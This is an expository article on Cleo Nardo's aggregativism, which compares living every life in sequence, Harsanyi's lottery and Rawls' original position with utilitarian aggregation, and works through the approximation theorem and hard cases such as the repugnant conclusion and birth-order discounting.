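# Aggregativism: Cleo Nardo's claim that aggregative principles approximate utilitarianism

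## Three ways to imagine living everyone's life

Aggregativism is a view in social ethics about how a social planner, an imagined decision-maker whose choices determine how things go for everyone, should choose. It holds that the planner should choose as a self-interested person would if that person were about to live everyone's lives combined into one. Cleo Nardo set out the view in 2024 in three posts on the online forum LessWrong. The first defines a family of such rules, which Nardo calls aggregative principles. The second, *Aggregative principles approximate utilitarian principles* (2024), proves that under certain assumptions about human preferences, these principles give the same verdicts as utilitarianism. In the third, Nardo argues that where the two approaches disagree, the planner does better to follow the aggregative one.

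Utilitarianism in its familiar form gives each person's well-being a number and ranks societies by a figure computed from those numbers, such as their sum (total utilitarianism) or their mean (average utilitarianism). These two rankings always agree when the number of people is fixed, but they can disagree when it varies. For example, ten people at level 6 have a higher total than five people at level 10 (60 against 50) but a lower average. Nardo uses "utilitarianism" more broadly, for any rule that gives each possible society a number and picks the options with the highest number. The objection to all such rules is that nobody knows how to write the numbers down.

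An aggregative planner converts a social outcome, which is a full description of how things go for everyone, into a personal outcome, which is a full description of how things go for one individual. The planner can then answer a moral question about society by asking what a self-interested person would think of that life, without having to assign a number to society as a whole.

### Sequence, lottery, ignorance

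The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), asks the reader to imagine living the life of every human being in order of birth. The first life begins in Africa some 300,000 years ago. When it ends, the reader travels back in time to be born as the second person, then the third, and so on through everyone yet to be born. MacAskill then asks how much carbon dioxide the reader would want people to emit today, and how careful the reader would want them to be with technologies that could destroy the future. Nardo turns the exercise into a rule called live every life once (LELO), which tells the planner to decide as if about to live all the lives in sequence, perhaps with a memory wipe between lives.

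The economist John Harsanyi, in papers of 1953 and 1955, proposed a prospect of ordinary length. The planner will live only one life, and a lottery decides which. Normally everyone has the same chance of coming up, because a planner with better odds of being one person than another would have a reason to favour that person. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition of a book first published in 1971, gives the arithmetic. If *n* people have well-being *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, the value of an equal chance of being each of them is

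(1/*n*)*u*₁ + (1/*n*)*u*₂ + … + (1/*n*)*u*ₙ = Σ*u*ᵢ / *n*,

which is the average. A planner with no aversion to risk who faces Harsanyi's lottery will therefore choose as an average utilitarian would.

John Rawls thought the lottery was a mistake. His original position puts people behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides who they are, and he denied that they could assign odds to the possibilities. Nothing they know about their society supports an equal chance of being anyone. The figure 1/*n* comes only from the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence either way, and Rawls held that people making such a grave and final choice would discount odds with no better basis. Nardo's version, also called Rawls' original position, likewise assigns no probabilities. The planner might turn out to be anyone and doesn't know how likely each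 possibility is, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. Rawls' parties, however, choose principles of justice once and for all, while Nardo's planner applies the device to each decision.

Rawls had another objection to the lottery. The sum above rates each life by the aims and standards of the person who lives it, so no single scheme of values lies behind the total, and Rawls doubted that such an expectation means anything. This objection is harder to confine to lotteries, because a planner who will live all the lives in turn must also decide whose standards to apply. Nardo's answer, in effect, is that one self-interested human judges the whole combined prospect. That restores a single point of view, but the planner may then be judging other people's lives by values those people do not share.

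### Where the idea of living every life comes from

MacAskill credits the thought experiment to Georgia Ray's post "The Funnel of Human Experience" (2018). He also mentions a similar premise in Andy Weir's short story "The Egg" (2009), in which a man who has just died learns that he will be reincarnated as every other human. The name LELO comes from the economist Loren Fryxell, whose 2024 paper "XU" is, Nardo thinks, the first formal treatment. Fryxell presented earlier work towards this paper in an Oxford talk, *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism* (2019). The talk assumed that people experience each alternative over time and gave axioms under which the value of an experience equals the intensity of preference at each instant, added up over its duration. With a further ethical postulate, society's preferences are utilitarian in those values.

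The idea is much older. The philosopher Roger Crisp's 2021 essay *Would Extinction be so Bad?* attributes it to C. I. Lewis, a leading Harvard philosopher of the mid-twentieth century. Nardo repeats the attribution without having traced it, but it is correct. Lewis presents the idea in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), which grew out of lectures from 1944 and devotes its last third to a theory of value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis*. Rawls quotes page 550, where Lewis says we are to assess value to several people as if their experiences were "included in that of a single person", and cites page 547 for the word "seriatim" (one after another). But Rawls notes that Lewis meant the device as an account of social value, and that his theory of right action was not utilitarian.

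Crisp imagines God offering you the chance to live through every painful and pleasurable experience that will ever occur if life on Earth continues. He would not be eager to accept. He suggests that perhaps no amount of later pleasure can make up for an hour of torture by electric shock, and the future holds a great many such hours. The same thought experiment therefore leads MacAskill to protect the future and Crisp to wonder whether extinction might be better. The only value built into the exercise is impartiality, and the conclusion depends on what the person facing the combined life happens to want.

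An idea from Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926) links the sequence to the lottery. For Ramsey, to believe something to degree *m*/*n* is to act as you would choose to act if you had to repeat the action *n* times, with the belief true in *m* of them and false in the rest. He added that we may need to suppose you don't remember the earlier rounds. Ramsey was writing about one person's gambles, but applied to whole lives, his idea suggests that a rational chooser should regard a one-in-three chance of each of three lives much as they would regard living all three.

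### One personal outcome for a whole society

Nardo's formal version needs two sets: *S*, the social outcomes, and *P*, the personal outcomes. A function γ gives the personal outcome γ(*i*, *s*) that person *i* faces when the social outcome is *s*. The social zeta function, ζ, then takes each social outcome *s* to one personal outcome ζ(*s*), and the planner must treat *s* exactly as a self-interested person would treat ζ(*s*). For a society of three people who face *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the principles give:

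- **Live every life once:** ζ(*s*) = *p*₁ ▹ *p*₂ ▹ *p*₃, which means living *p*₁, then *p*₂, then *p*₃.
- **Harsanyi's lottery:** ζ(*s*) = ⟨*p*₁ : 1/3 | *p*₂ : 1/3 | *p*₃ : 1/3⟩, a one-in-three chance of each.
- **Rawls' original position:** ζ(*s*) = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂ ⊕ *p*₃, which means facing one of them with no odds attached.

For this to work, the set *P* must contain lotteries and open possibilities as well as definite lives. For LELO, it must also contain lifetimes of many thousands of years, which no human has ever had to form a preference about.

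Nardo describes this common structure as underexplored, though Rawls had already compared the three ideas. He observed that the average principle suits a single rational person who takes a chance on who to be, while the total principle suits a perfect altruist who chooses as if certain to live through everyone's experiences. Rawls took this as a reason to reject the total principle, because it merges separate people into one and so "mistakes impersonality for impartiality". He contrasted it with a case from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), in which you know that you will split into all the members of society, each with separate experiences and memories. This case involves no gamble and no combined life, so in Nardo's terms there is no ζ(*s*) to consult. Rawls found it unclear what such a person would choose, but thought his own principles of justice looked more plausible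 here than maximizing the sum. If he is right, impartial self-interest alone does not lead to utilitarian answers, which depend largely on combining everyone's lives into one.

The way of combining lives also matters, because each one discards different information. LELO arranges the population as a list, which keeps the order and number of the lives. Harsanyi's lottery uses a distribution, which keeps only their proportions. Rawls' original position uses a set, which keeps only whether each outcome occurs. Nardo compares a society of 100 rich people and one poor person with a society of 100 poor people and one rich person. The last column below doubles the first society, which goes slightly beyond Nardo's formal set-up, where every social outcome has the same finite population.

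| Principle | 100 rich, 1 poor | 1 rich, 100 poor | 200 rich, 2 poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live every life once | 101 lives, 100 of them rich | 101 lives, 1 of them rich | 202 lives, 200 of them rich |
| Harsanyi's lottery | 100/101 chance of wealth | 1/101 chance of wealth | 100/101 chance of wealth |
| Rawls' original position | wealth or poverty, no odds | wealth or poverty, no odds | wealth or poverty, no odds |

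The bottom row never changes because *p* ⊕ *p* = *p*, so a second person in the same situation adds nothing to the set. A planner who prepares for the worst will value *p* ⊕ *p*′ at the lower of the two values, min{*u*(*p*), *u*(*p*′)}, so only the situation of the poor affects the result, however few they are. Nardo calls this a "tyranny of the unfortunate" and finds a matching bias in each of the other principles. In a list, a planner who discounts later experiences by a factor β per year favors people born early. The value of two lives is then *u*(*p*₁ ▹ *p*₂) = *u*(*p*₁) + β^*d* · *u*(*p*₂), where *d* is the length of the first life. With β at 0.99 and lives of 80 years, the second life counts for about 45% as much as the first and the third for about 20%.

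A lottery is dangerous when people's chances are unequal. Suppose a planner must divide a fixed stock of goods among people whose chances in the lottery are λ₁, …, λₙ, and each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The best division gives more to people with a larger λ. If value grows with the logarithm of goods, person i's share of the stock is exactly λᵢ, so someone with twice another person's chance gets twice as much.

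### Collections in general

Lists, distributions and sets are all examples of monads, a term from category theory. For Nardo's purposes, a monad is a kind of collection. Its definition specifies what counts as a collection of any given items, and how to replace each member while keeping the arrangement the same, as when a list of people becomes a list of their lives. It also specifies how to make a collection from a single item and how to flatten a collection of collections into one.

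An algebra for a monad is a way of reducing any such collection to a single item, subject to two laws. Reducing a collection of one must return the item itself, and reducing a collection of collections must give the same answer whether one flattens it first or reduces the inner collections first. Joining lives end to end obeys these laws. For example, joining the lives within each generation and then joining the generations gives the same long life as joining everyone's lives at once.

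Nardo uses these two notions to give a general recipe, in which we represent the population as a collection of some kind, replace each person with the personal outcome they face, and reduce the result to a single personal outcome. Any monad with a suitable algebra yields a principle. For instance, using a multiset, which records how many times each item appears but ignores order, would remove LELO's favouritism towards the early-born, provided that the order of experiences made no difference to the combined outcome.

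Many of the principles the recipe produces have no moral appeal, as Nardo's own examples show. One has the planner live every life simultaneously, and Nardo doubts that anyone's preferences about something so alien would track anything morally important. Another describes each life by a row of numbers and keeps the larger number in each position, so combining two people gives the wealth of the wealthier and the sickness of the sicker. Nardo also raises the possibility of averaging such numbers inside a language model. To rule out the worst cases, Nardo requires monotonicity, which means that when individuals' personal outcomes are better, the self-interested planner must judge the combined outcome better too. This requirement concerns what people want, and the mathematics of monads doesn't guarantee it.

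A commenter on the opening post objected that a monad need not be a kind of collection, even if every kind of collection is a monad. The commenter gave the example of a "whoops" monad that loses some of its members and puts a star in their place, so that the numbers 1 to 7 become 1, 2 and a star. Nardo conceded that "every monad formalises a different notion of collection" was a bit strong. Vector spaces also come from a monad, whose "collections" include two milks plus one egg minus three sugars, and few people would call that a collection. But Nardo also cited a theorem that, with two exceptions, a monad keeps one-member collections of different items distinct. The theorem rules out the whoops example, which would turn both 3 and 4 into the star. The commenter replied that this addressed the strongest reasons for worrying, though not exactly the original worry.

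The theorem does not rule out the commenter's other example, the identity monad, whose "collections" are single items. Under Nardo's recipe with this monad, the planner must represent the whole population by one person, so the combined life is that person's own.

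## Why the combined life gives roughly utilitarian answers

Nardo's theorem gives conditions under which a planner who imagines living everyone's life makes the same choices as a planner who computes a utilitarian score. To state it, Nardo writes both kinds of rule in the same form. Suppose the options are tax rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. A function *f* gives the social outcome *f*(*x*) that would follow from each option *x*. A utilitarian planner has a social utility function *u*, which turns social outcomes into numbers. Applying *f* and then *u*, written *u*∘*f*, attaches a number to each tax rate, and the planner may choose anything in

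argmax(*u*∘*f*),

the set of options with the highest number. The set has several members if there is a tie.

An aggregative planner uses ζ where the utilitarian uses *u*. Applying *f* and then ζ attaches a personal outcome to each tax rate, such as the long life of living as every taxpayer in turn. A choice model Π then returns the options that a self-interested human might choose when faced with those prospects. If one option leads to finding a dollar and another to drowning in a swamp, a sensible Π returns only the dollar. The planner may choose anything in

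Π(ζ∘*f*).

### The theorem and its proof

Write comb for the operation that combines separate personal outcomes into one, whether by sequence, lottery or open possibility. When the members of a society *s* face *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the planner imagines facing ζ(*s*) = comb(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ). Write agg for the corresponding operation on numbers, which is the sum for LELO, the mean for Harsanyi's lottery and the minimum for Rawls' original position. The theorem has three conditions:

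- Maximisation: the self-interested human chooses whatever has the highest personal utility *v*. For any assignment *g* of personal outcomes to options, Π(*g*) = argmax(*v*∘*g*).
- Combination: the value of a combined outcome is the sum, mean or minimum of the separate values. That is, *v*(comb(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)) = agg(*v*(*p*₁), …, *v*(*p*ₙ)).
- Matching: social utility is that same sum, mean or minimum, so *u*(*s*) = agg(*v*(*p*₁), …, *v*(*p*ₙ)).

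The proof takes two lines. By the definition of ζ, then combination, then matching,

*v*(ζ(*s*)) = *v*(comb(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ)) = agg(*v*(*p*₁), …, *v*(*p*ₙ)) = *u*(*s*).

Hence *u* = *v*∘ζ, and with maximisation this gives

Π(ζ∘*f*) = argmax(*v*∘ζ∘*f*) = argmax(*u*∘*f*).

The two planners accept exactly the same options, whatever the options lead to.

The maximisation condition alone makes an aggregative planner a utilitarian in Nardo's broad sense, because *v*∘ζ is already a function from social outcomes to numbers and the planner maximises it. The combination condition determines which function it is. The matching condition only specifies which utilitarian to compare the planner with. Someone who maximises gross world product or deducts points for inequality is also a utilitarian in the broad sense, but the theorem doesn't connect LELO to either.

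Maximisation is a strong assumption. If two options lead to the same personal outcome, a human who is willing to choose one must also be willing to choose the other, so the human cannot object to an option for reasons other than its results.

Nardo thinks the theorem explains why MacAskill, Harsanyi and Rawls each used their thought experiment to defend the principle they did. MacAskill's sequence supports a total utilitarianism that counts people in the far future fully, Harsanyi's lottery supports average utilitarianism, and Rawls' original position supports his difference principle, which favours the worst off. The match with Rawls is loose, because his principle compares people's shares of goods such as income and wealth, while Nardo takes the minimum of their utilities.

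### Three small societies

Suppose *v* gives the lives in three societies the following values.

| Society | Lives | Sum (LELO) | Mean (Harsanyi's lottery) | Minimum (Rawls' original position) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 2 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 14, 6, 1 | 21 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 10, 6 | 16 | 8 | 6 |

In B the best-off person has four units more than in A, and the worst-off person has one unit less. Planners who follow LELO or the lottery prefer B, and a planner who follows Rawls' original position prefers A. The sum and the mean rank A and B the same way because both have the same number of people. Nardo's formal set-up fixes the population, so within it LELO and an equal lottery always agree, provided the theorem's conditions hold for both with the same *v*. They disagree only when the number of people varies, as with C, which has the lowest sum of the three and the highest mean.

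Even then, C's ranking under the lottery depends on how one extends the set-up. One could still count three people and give the missing person an empty outcome worth 0. The sum for C stays at 16, but the mean drops to 16/3, or about 5.3, and the lottery ranks the societies in the same order as LELO. (The minimum falls from 6 to 0.) To get average utilitarianism from the lottery, the planner must also exclude people who never exist from the draw.

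### Do people value combined lives this way?

For LELO, combination requires *v*(*p* ▹ *q*) = *v*(*p*) + *v*(*q*), with an empty life worth nothing. Order therefore can't matter, but Nardo objects that people seem to prefer learning to unlearning, and a history of improvement to the same moments arranged as a decline. Later experiences also can't be discounted.

The condition also excludes a taste for novelty. Let *p* be reading *Moby Dick* and *q* reading *Oliver Twist*. Someone who has just read either book would rather read the other next, so they prefer *p* ▹ *q* to *p* ▹ *p*, and *q* ▹ *p* to *q* ▹ *q*. If values add, the first preference implies that *v*(*q*) is greater than *v*(*p*), and the second implies the reverse. A taste for consistency causes the same contradiction with the inequalities reversed. After a decade of marriage, many people would prefer a second decade with the same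 person to a decade with someone new, whichever of the two they had married first.

Most of these examples take place within a single life, though, and LELO only joins whole lives. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) examines the same device as a way to make sense of adding different people's well-being, and notes that it doesn't require well-being to add up within a life. A life can be better because it improves over time and still count as one unit in the sequence. If the planner also imagines a memory wipe between lives, a reader can come to *Moby Dick* fresh in each one.

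Adding up the values of whole lives raises its own problems. It implies that living a good life again is always an improvement, so ten repetitions are better than nine. Nebel thinks a person could reasonably judge their own life good and still not want to repeat it over and over, or at least prefer a series of different lives that are just as good. He also imagines someone who spends one life advancing justice in their society and then returns as a despicable person who ruins that work. This seems worse than doing great injustice first and devoting the next life to reparations, even if the separate lives are equally good in both sequences. Erasing the person's memory between lives doesn't remove that intuition, because the tragedy doesn't depend on anyone remembering it. The combined life is also impossible under some theories of personal identity. If survival requires psychological continuity,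 nobody could die, lose all memory and go on to live as someone else.

For Harsanyi's lottery, the condition is that a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its prizes. This is the expected utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and it too excludes some recognisable attitudes. A person might not care whether they die on Monday or Tuesday but hate having the day decided by lottery. Someone else might like leaving the choice between two equally attractive spouses to chance. The theory also requires value to change smoothly with probability, so it rules out placing extra value on reducing the chance of a catastrophe all the way to zero.

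Rawls' original position requires a more extreme assumption. If *p* is horrific torture and *q* a comfortable life, then not knowing which one you will get must be exactly as bad as certain torture. Almost everyone would prefer the uncertainty, because they might get the comfortable life. Nardo still thinks this pessimism is approximately right when there are no probabilities at all to use, and notes that planners use worst-case rules such as Abraham Wald's maximin model and robust optimisation. The obvious alternative, valuing an uncertain outcome at its best case, is even less plausible.

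The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. Nardo's algebra excludes it because its result depends on how the possibilities are grouped. With equal weights, possibilities worth 0 and 10 are together worth 5. Combining that 5 with another possibility worth 10 gives 7.5, but putting all three possibilities in one set gives 5, because the worst is 0 and the best is 10. So some of the minimum's appeal here comes from the requirement that grouping make no difference, which has no bearing on how cautious a person should be.

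Nardo judges that people come much closer to the condition for lotteries than to the one for sequences. Mainstream economics assumes expected utility, while its usual models of discounting break additivity over time. For Rawls' original position Nardo accepts the combination condition, but only for a kind of ignorance that people rarely encounter, and considers the three conditions taken together probably least plausible there. (Whether Π should describe real people or ideally rational ones is a separate dispute.)

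### How close is "approximately"?

Nardo claims that the aggregative rule approximates the utilitarian one to the degree that the conditions hold, but doesn't quantify how closely they hold or how close the approximation is. A simple bound follows if maximisation holds and *v*(ζ(*s*)) never differs from *u*(*s*) by more than δ. The planner might overrate one option by δ and underrate the best option by δ, so its choice can fall short of the utilitarian optimum by at most 2δ. In the example above, the sums for A and B differ by 3, so a LELO planner must still choose B over A if δ = 1, but could choose A if δ = 2.

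For LELO, however, δ can grow with the population. If joining two lives shifts their total value by up to η, then joining *n* lives can shift it by up to (*n* − 1)η, which is almost 100 billion times η for a history of 100 billion lives. The error per life stays below η, so the planner might still be right about whether history as a whole is worth living through. But a policy that affects a few thousand people changes the sum by much less than the possible error, so the planner can reliably compare outcomes only if the errors are nearly the same with and without the policy. Discounting distorts the total more, because it removes a larger share of value from each successive life.

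Harsanyi's 1955 paper contains a related aggregation theorem with an exact result. If each individual and the planner rank risky options by expected utility, and the planner is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant. The theorem doesn't depend on imagining oneself in a lottery. The weights are not necessarily equal, and ruling out negative ones takes a slightly stronger assumption.

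Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a planner who respects unanimity only roughly. Whenever everyone finds *x* at least as good as *y*, the planner's utility for *x* is at most ε below that for *y*. There is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights, that is within ε/2 of the planner's utility for every option. Conversely, if the planner's utility is this close to such a sum, it satisfies the rough unanimity condition with the same ε.

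One of Nascimento's examples shows how the approximation can become useless. There are three prizes and two people. One wants only the first prize, and the other wants either of the other two equally, so both are indifferent between the second and third. The planner values the first prize at 0, the second at α and the third at 1. If α is 0.9, the planner departs from this shared indifference by 0.1, and a weighted sum comes within 0.05 of the planner's utility. If α is 0, the departure is 1, the full range of the planner's utility, and no weighted sum does better than giving every prize the same score.

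This bound does not apply to Nardo's theorem. Nascimento assumes exact expected utility and a fixed population, and relaxes only the planner's respect for unanimity. Nardo's approximation must cover people whose own preferences violate the combination condition. Until someone bounds the resulting errors, we can use the approximation to identify where the two planners might disagree, but not to estimate by how much.

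### Can the planner do without cardinal utility?

The aggregative rule requires only Π, and one could in principle write Π down as a record of which lives a person would choose from which menus. Similarly, the aggregation theorems in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) take all comparisons within and between people from a single "individual preorder", a ranking that can have ties and gaps.

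The rule still needs comparisons between people, because one chooser has to rank a farmer's life against a monk's. Harsanyi made these comparisons using what Greaves and Lederman call extended preferences in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016). These are, roughly, preferences over situations whose description includes the preferences of the people in them, so one can compare being a farmer with a farmer's tastes to being a monk with a monk's. Nardo's *v* plays the same role. Two choosers with different extended preferences will give the planner different advice.

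Comparing the rule with utilitarianism requires numerical values, and the principles differ in how much information those values must carry. Rawls' original position requires only a ranking, because the worst life remains the worst however the values change, as long as their order stays the same. The lottery requires an interval scale, such as Celsius, on which the sizes of differences are meaningful but the zero is a convention.

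An interval scale is too weak for LELO once populations vary. Subtracting 5 from the value of every life in the earlier example changes nothing on an interval scale, but it reverses the ranking by sums. A's lives become 5, 1 and −3, with a sum of 3, while C's become 5 and 1, with a sum of 6. Before the subtraction, A led by 18 to 16. The means become 1 for A and 3 for C, so C still leads by 2. Nebel concludes that sums need a ratio scale, like that for mass, on which zero is not arbitrary. He adds that choosing a level and calling it zero isn't enough, just as calling the freezing point of water zero doesn't mean that ice water has no temperature.

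Time may provide the missing zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility by asking which gambles people would accept, a method that yields only an interval scale. *Measuring the hedonimeter* (Skyrms and Narens 2018) replaces chance with objective time and obtains a ratio scale of pleasure. Fryxell's theory adds up intensity of preference over time, and the resulting utility is likewise unique up to multiplication by a positive number. One can change the unit but not the zero, and a stretch of experience with zero intensity adds nothing however long it lasts. The utility of two experiences placed end to end is then the sum of their utilities, as LELO requires, so long as joining them doesn't alter the intensities.

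Nebel asks the more general question of when a ranking of life-sequences yields numbers that add. He borrows the answer from the theory of measuring length by laying rods end to end. The ranking must be transitive, must compare every pair of sequences, and must be unaffected by how one groups the lives being joined. It must also satisfy two more contentious axioms:

- Independence: *a* is at least as good as *b* exactly when adding the same life *c* to both, before or after, leaves *a* at least as good.
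- Archimedean: if *a* is better than *b*, then for any *c* and *d*, enough repetitions of *a* followed by *c* are at least as good as the same number of repetitions of *b* followed by *d*.

Together the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for an additive scale that is unique except for its unit. If the human's preferences obey the axioms, a LELO planner doesn't have to assume cardinal utility, because the scale follows from the preferences. If the preferences break the axioms, the planner may still get clear advice from Π, but no additive scale represents those preferences.

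Independence fails both for someone who dislikes repeated lives and in the story of the ruined work. The Archimedean axiom would fail if, as Crisp suggests, no amount of later pleasure could make up for an hour of torture. Let *a* be a mildly pleasant life, *b* and *d* empty ones, and *c* the torture. The axiom then implies that enough mildly pleasant lives followed by the torture are at least as good as nothing at all. Someone who rejects this can still follow LELO, but will not choose as a total utilitarian would.

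It is also hard to give up the Archimedean axiom only for very large goods. Nebel argues this for segments of a single life, and the argument also applies to whole lives. Suppose a thousand equally happy lives in a row are better than any number of drab ones. If enough drab lives could match one happy life, then by independence a thousand times as many could match all thousand. So one happy life must also be better than any number of drab lives.

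Sequences of lives and lotteries over lives may yield different scales, even when each yields one. In a related criticism of Harsanyi, which Nebel discusses, Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that a theorem can show that the planner maximises a sum of utility numbers without showing that those numbers measure amounts of well-being. Suppose a person ranks sequences by the total good *T* they contain but is cautious about gambles, and ranks those by the expected value of √*T*. Two people could have lives worth 16 and 0, or 7 and 7. Lived in sequence, the unequal lives total 16 and the equal ones 14. In a lottery with an equal chance of each life, the unequal lives score (4 + 0)/2 = 2 and the equal ones about 2.65. This person's preferences therefore lead the LELO planner to choose the unequal society and the lottery planner to choose the equal one.

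## What the principles say about hard cases

When people's preferences don't meet the conditions of Nardo's theorem, aggregative and utilitarian planners can reach different answers. Nardo thinks this happens in several well-known problem cases for utilitarianism, and that the aggregative answers are closer to what most people believe.

### Many drab lives or a few excellent ones

The best-known objection to total utilitarianism is the repugnant conclusion, which Derek Parfit described in 1984. Nebel's *Totalism without Repugnance* states it as the claim that for any number of excellent lives, there is some number of lives barely worth living whose existence would be better. Under total utilitarianism, ten billion flourishing people would therefore seem to be worse than some much larger number of oysters with short, mildly pleasant lives. An average utilitarian prefers the people, and so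 does a planner who looks only at the worst-off individual.

LELO turns this into a choice between a very long mediocre life and a shorter superb one. Nardo expects most people to care about both length and quality, which would put LELO between total and average utilitarianism, and closer to total. One reader, commenting on the 2024 LessWrong post *Population ethics and the value of variety*, put the mixture at two-thirds total and one-third average, but preferred the opposite proportions.

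Nardo's example of such a preference is exponential discounting, which favours people born early. Nardo doesn't choose a discount rate, so the table below shows the weight of later lives at several rates. It assumes that all lives are equally good and last 80 years, and that the first has a weight of 1.

| Discount rate per year | Second life | Tenth life | Endless series of lives |
|---|---|---|---|
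| 0 | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.93 | 126 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 0.49 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.0008 | 1.8 |

At 1%, an endless series of people at the same level is worth less than twice as much as one person at that level. This blocks the repugnant conclusion, because a single life at level 100 is better than any number of lives at level 1. But a single life at level 10 is also better than an endless series at level 5, which is worth about 9.1. This is far from total utilitarianism, and it isn't much like average utilitarianism either, since the first three people receive about 91% of the weight.

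With no discounting, the repugnant conclusion returns, and 10,001 lives at level 1 outweigh 100 lives at level 100. A very low rate would keep LELO close to total utilitarianism for a large population. But for the last of 8 billion people to get even half the weight of the first, the rate would have to be about one trillionth per year, which is too low to detect in a person's behaviour.

A person can also fall between the two views without discounting, for example by valuing a combined life at its average quality times the square root of the number of lives in it. Then 100 lives at level 100 are worth 1,000, and so are a million lives at level 1. Adding one more life at level 1 makes the million drab lives the better option, so the repugnant conclusion still holds, though with larger numbers. To avoid it altogether, the person must cap how much any amount of drab life can be worth, and a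 general wish to balance length against quality doesn't imply such a cap.

### Birth order and the ancient Egyptians

Gustav, a colleague of Fryxell's who commented on Nardo's third post, pointed out that a utilitarian who favors discounting can discount. Nardo agreed, but suspected that utilitarians adopted discounting because it describes self-interested people well. Aggregativism also incorporates those people's other attitudes, such as aversion to risk.

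Nardo also thinks that LELO discounts more sensibly than discounted utilitarianism does. Discounted utilitarianism normally discounts by calendar years, while a LELO planner discounts by the years of life that come earlier in the sequence, which Nardo calls population time. If *N*(*t*) people are alive at time *t*, the population time of an event at *T* is roughly the integral of *N*(*t*) up to *T*, so with 8 billion people alive, each calendar year adds 8 billion years. A crowded century reduces the weight of later generations more than a sparsely populated one does. This makes sense for someone living all the lives in turn, because they wait longer to reach the later ones, but it is less clear why a baby boom should make later people matter less to anyone else.

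Gustav also worried that discounting requires an order and that any order may be arbitrary. Nardo defended MacAskill's choice, order of birth, as "non-arbitrary-ish". It suits people who care how their experiences are arranged, for instance because they want things to improve. Relativity makes the order of some distant births depend on the observer, so Nardo would use the planner's frame of reference. Nardo added that any other order faces the Egyptology objection.

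That objection began as a criticism of average utilitarianism. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* traces it to the philosopher Jeff McMahan in 1981 and credits Parfit with the Egyptians example. Suppose a couple is deciding whether to have a child. The child will lower the average well-being of everyone who ever lives if the ancient Egyptians were very happy and raise it if they were miserable, so the couple would have to study ancient Egypt to find out whether they may have the child.

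LELO avoids this by ordering lives by birth, which puts every past life before every future one. Under exponential discounting, the past lives multiply the value of every future life by the same factor, which can't change their ranking. In alphabetical order, thousands of Egyptians might fall between two future people, and the number of Egyptians would affect how much the second person counted relative to the first.

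But this protection disappears if the human also cares about improvement. To know whether a child's life would continue an upward trend, the planner must know how good the earlier lives were. So the preference that makes birth order look natural also makes the verdict depend on how well the Egyptians lived. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* argues that the simplest way to avoid all such objections is full separability, which means that people unaffected by a choice never influence the verdict. Combined with some other plausible assumptions, separability leads to a family of additive rules that includes total utilitarianism. A planner who favours the early-born rejects one of those assumptions, anonymity, which says that it makes no difference who has which life.

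Nardo was less troubled by Egyptology in an exchange about average utilitarianism itself. A commenter thought Harsanyi had been wrong to argue for that view, and imagined a world containing one person with a terrible life at −100. An average utilitarian would approve of pushing that person down to −101 while adding many people at −99. (Two are enough, because the average rises to about −99.7.)

Nardo prefers total to average utilitarianism, but replied with a case that favors the average view. Alice can create one copy of herself at level 10 or two copies at level 9. She doesn't yet know her own level, but she knows that an ancestor created her by a similar mechanism and probably chose as she will. Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news. That act is creating one copy, because it suggests that she is at level 10 herself. Average utilitarianism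 also favors one copy, but the commenter answered that the two theories don't always agree. If ten other people exist at level 1, one copy at level 10 raises the average to about 1.8, while two copies at level 9 raise it to about 2.3.

Nardo admitted to being confused by this area, where many theories make distant facts relevant, and wondered whether Egyptology was really so suspicious. If it isn't, Nardo has one less reason to prefer birth order.

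### Amy and Bobby

Discounting by birth order can also lead a planner to harm everyone. A commenter on the third post gave an example in which Amy will be born first, with welfare 98, and Bobby second, with welfare 100. The planner can cause Bobby to be born first instead, but this lowers Amy's welfare to 97 and Bobby's to 99. Choosing to do so violates the Pareto principle, under which a planner should not choose an outcome that is worse for everyone.

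If the second life counts for a fraction *r* of the first, the original outcome is worth 98 + 100*r* and the harmful one 99 + 97*r*. The planner chooses the harm when *r* is below one-third. With 80-year lives, that requires a discount rate above about 1.4% a year. At 1%, the planner leaves Amy and Bobby alone only if they are next to each other in the sequence. If one other person is born between them, the later life counts for about 0.20 of the earlier one, and the planner harms them both.

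Nardo conceded that LELO with discounting violates Pareto, but thought human psychology would make the violations less serious, because people are not imprudent enough to accept extreme suffering just to rearrange their experiences. Nardo also suggested basing the model on someone unusually good at delaying gratification, training a neural-network model to be more patient, or idealising away the concern with the order of experiences. Each change would make the planner less like an ordinary human, which Nardo considered a drawback.

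### Torture for the sake of tiny benefits

In one hard case, a policy would give all but one of a society's *n* comfortable people a tiny benefit and subject the remaining person to a lifetime of unrelenting torture. If each benefit raises a person's welfare by *b* and the torture reduces its victim's welfare by *T*, total and average utilitarians must adopt the policy once (*n* − 1)*b* exceeds *T*. When *T* is a million times *b*, a little over a million people are enough. Of the three utilitarian rules Nardo discusses, only maximising the minimum welfare rejects the policy at every population size.

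Under Harsanyi's lottery, the planner imagines a 1/*n* chance of the torture and otherwise a certain tiny gain. Someone who maximises expected utility will accept this gamble at the same population size as the average utilitarian. People will refuse it at every *n* only if they treat a zero risk of torture as special. Nardo finds this plausible because humans don't represent probabilities with infinite precision. People may treat any nonzero risk below some small probability ε as if it were ε. They would then refuse at every *n* provided that ε*T* is greater than *b*, so in the example ε must be more than one in a million. Nardo says that whether people think this way is an empirical question.

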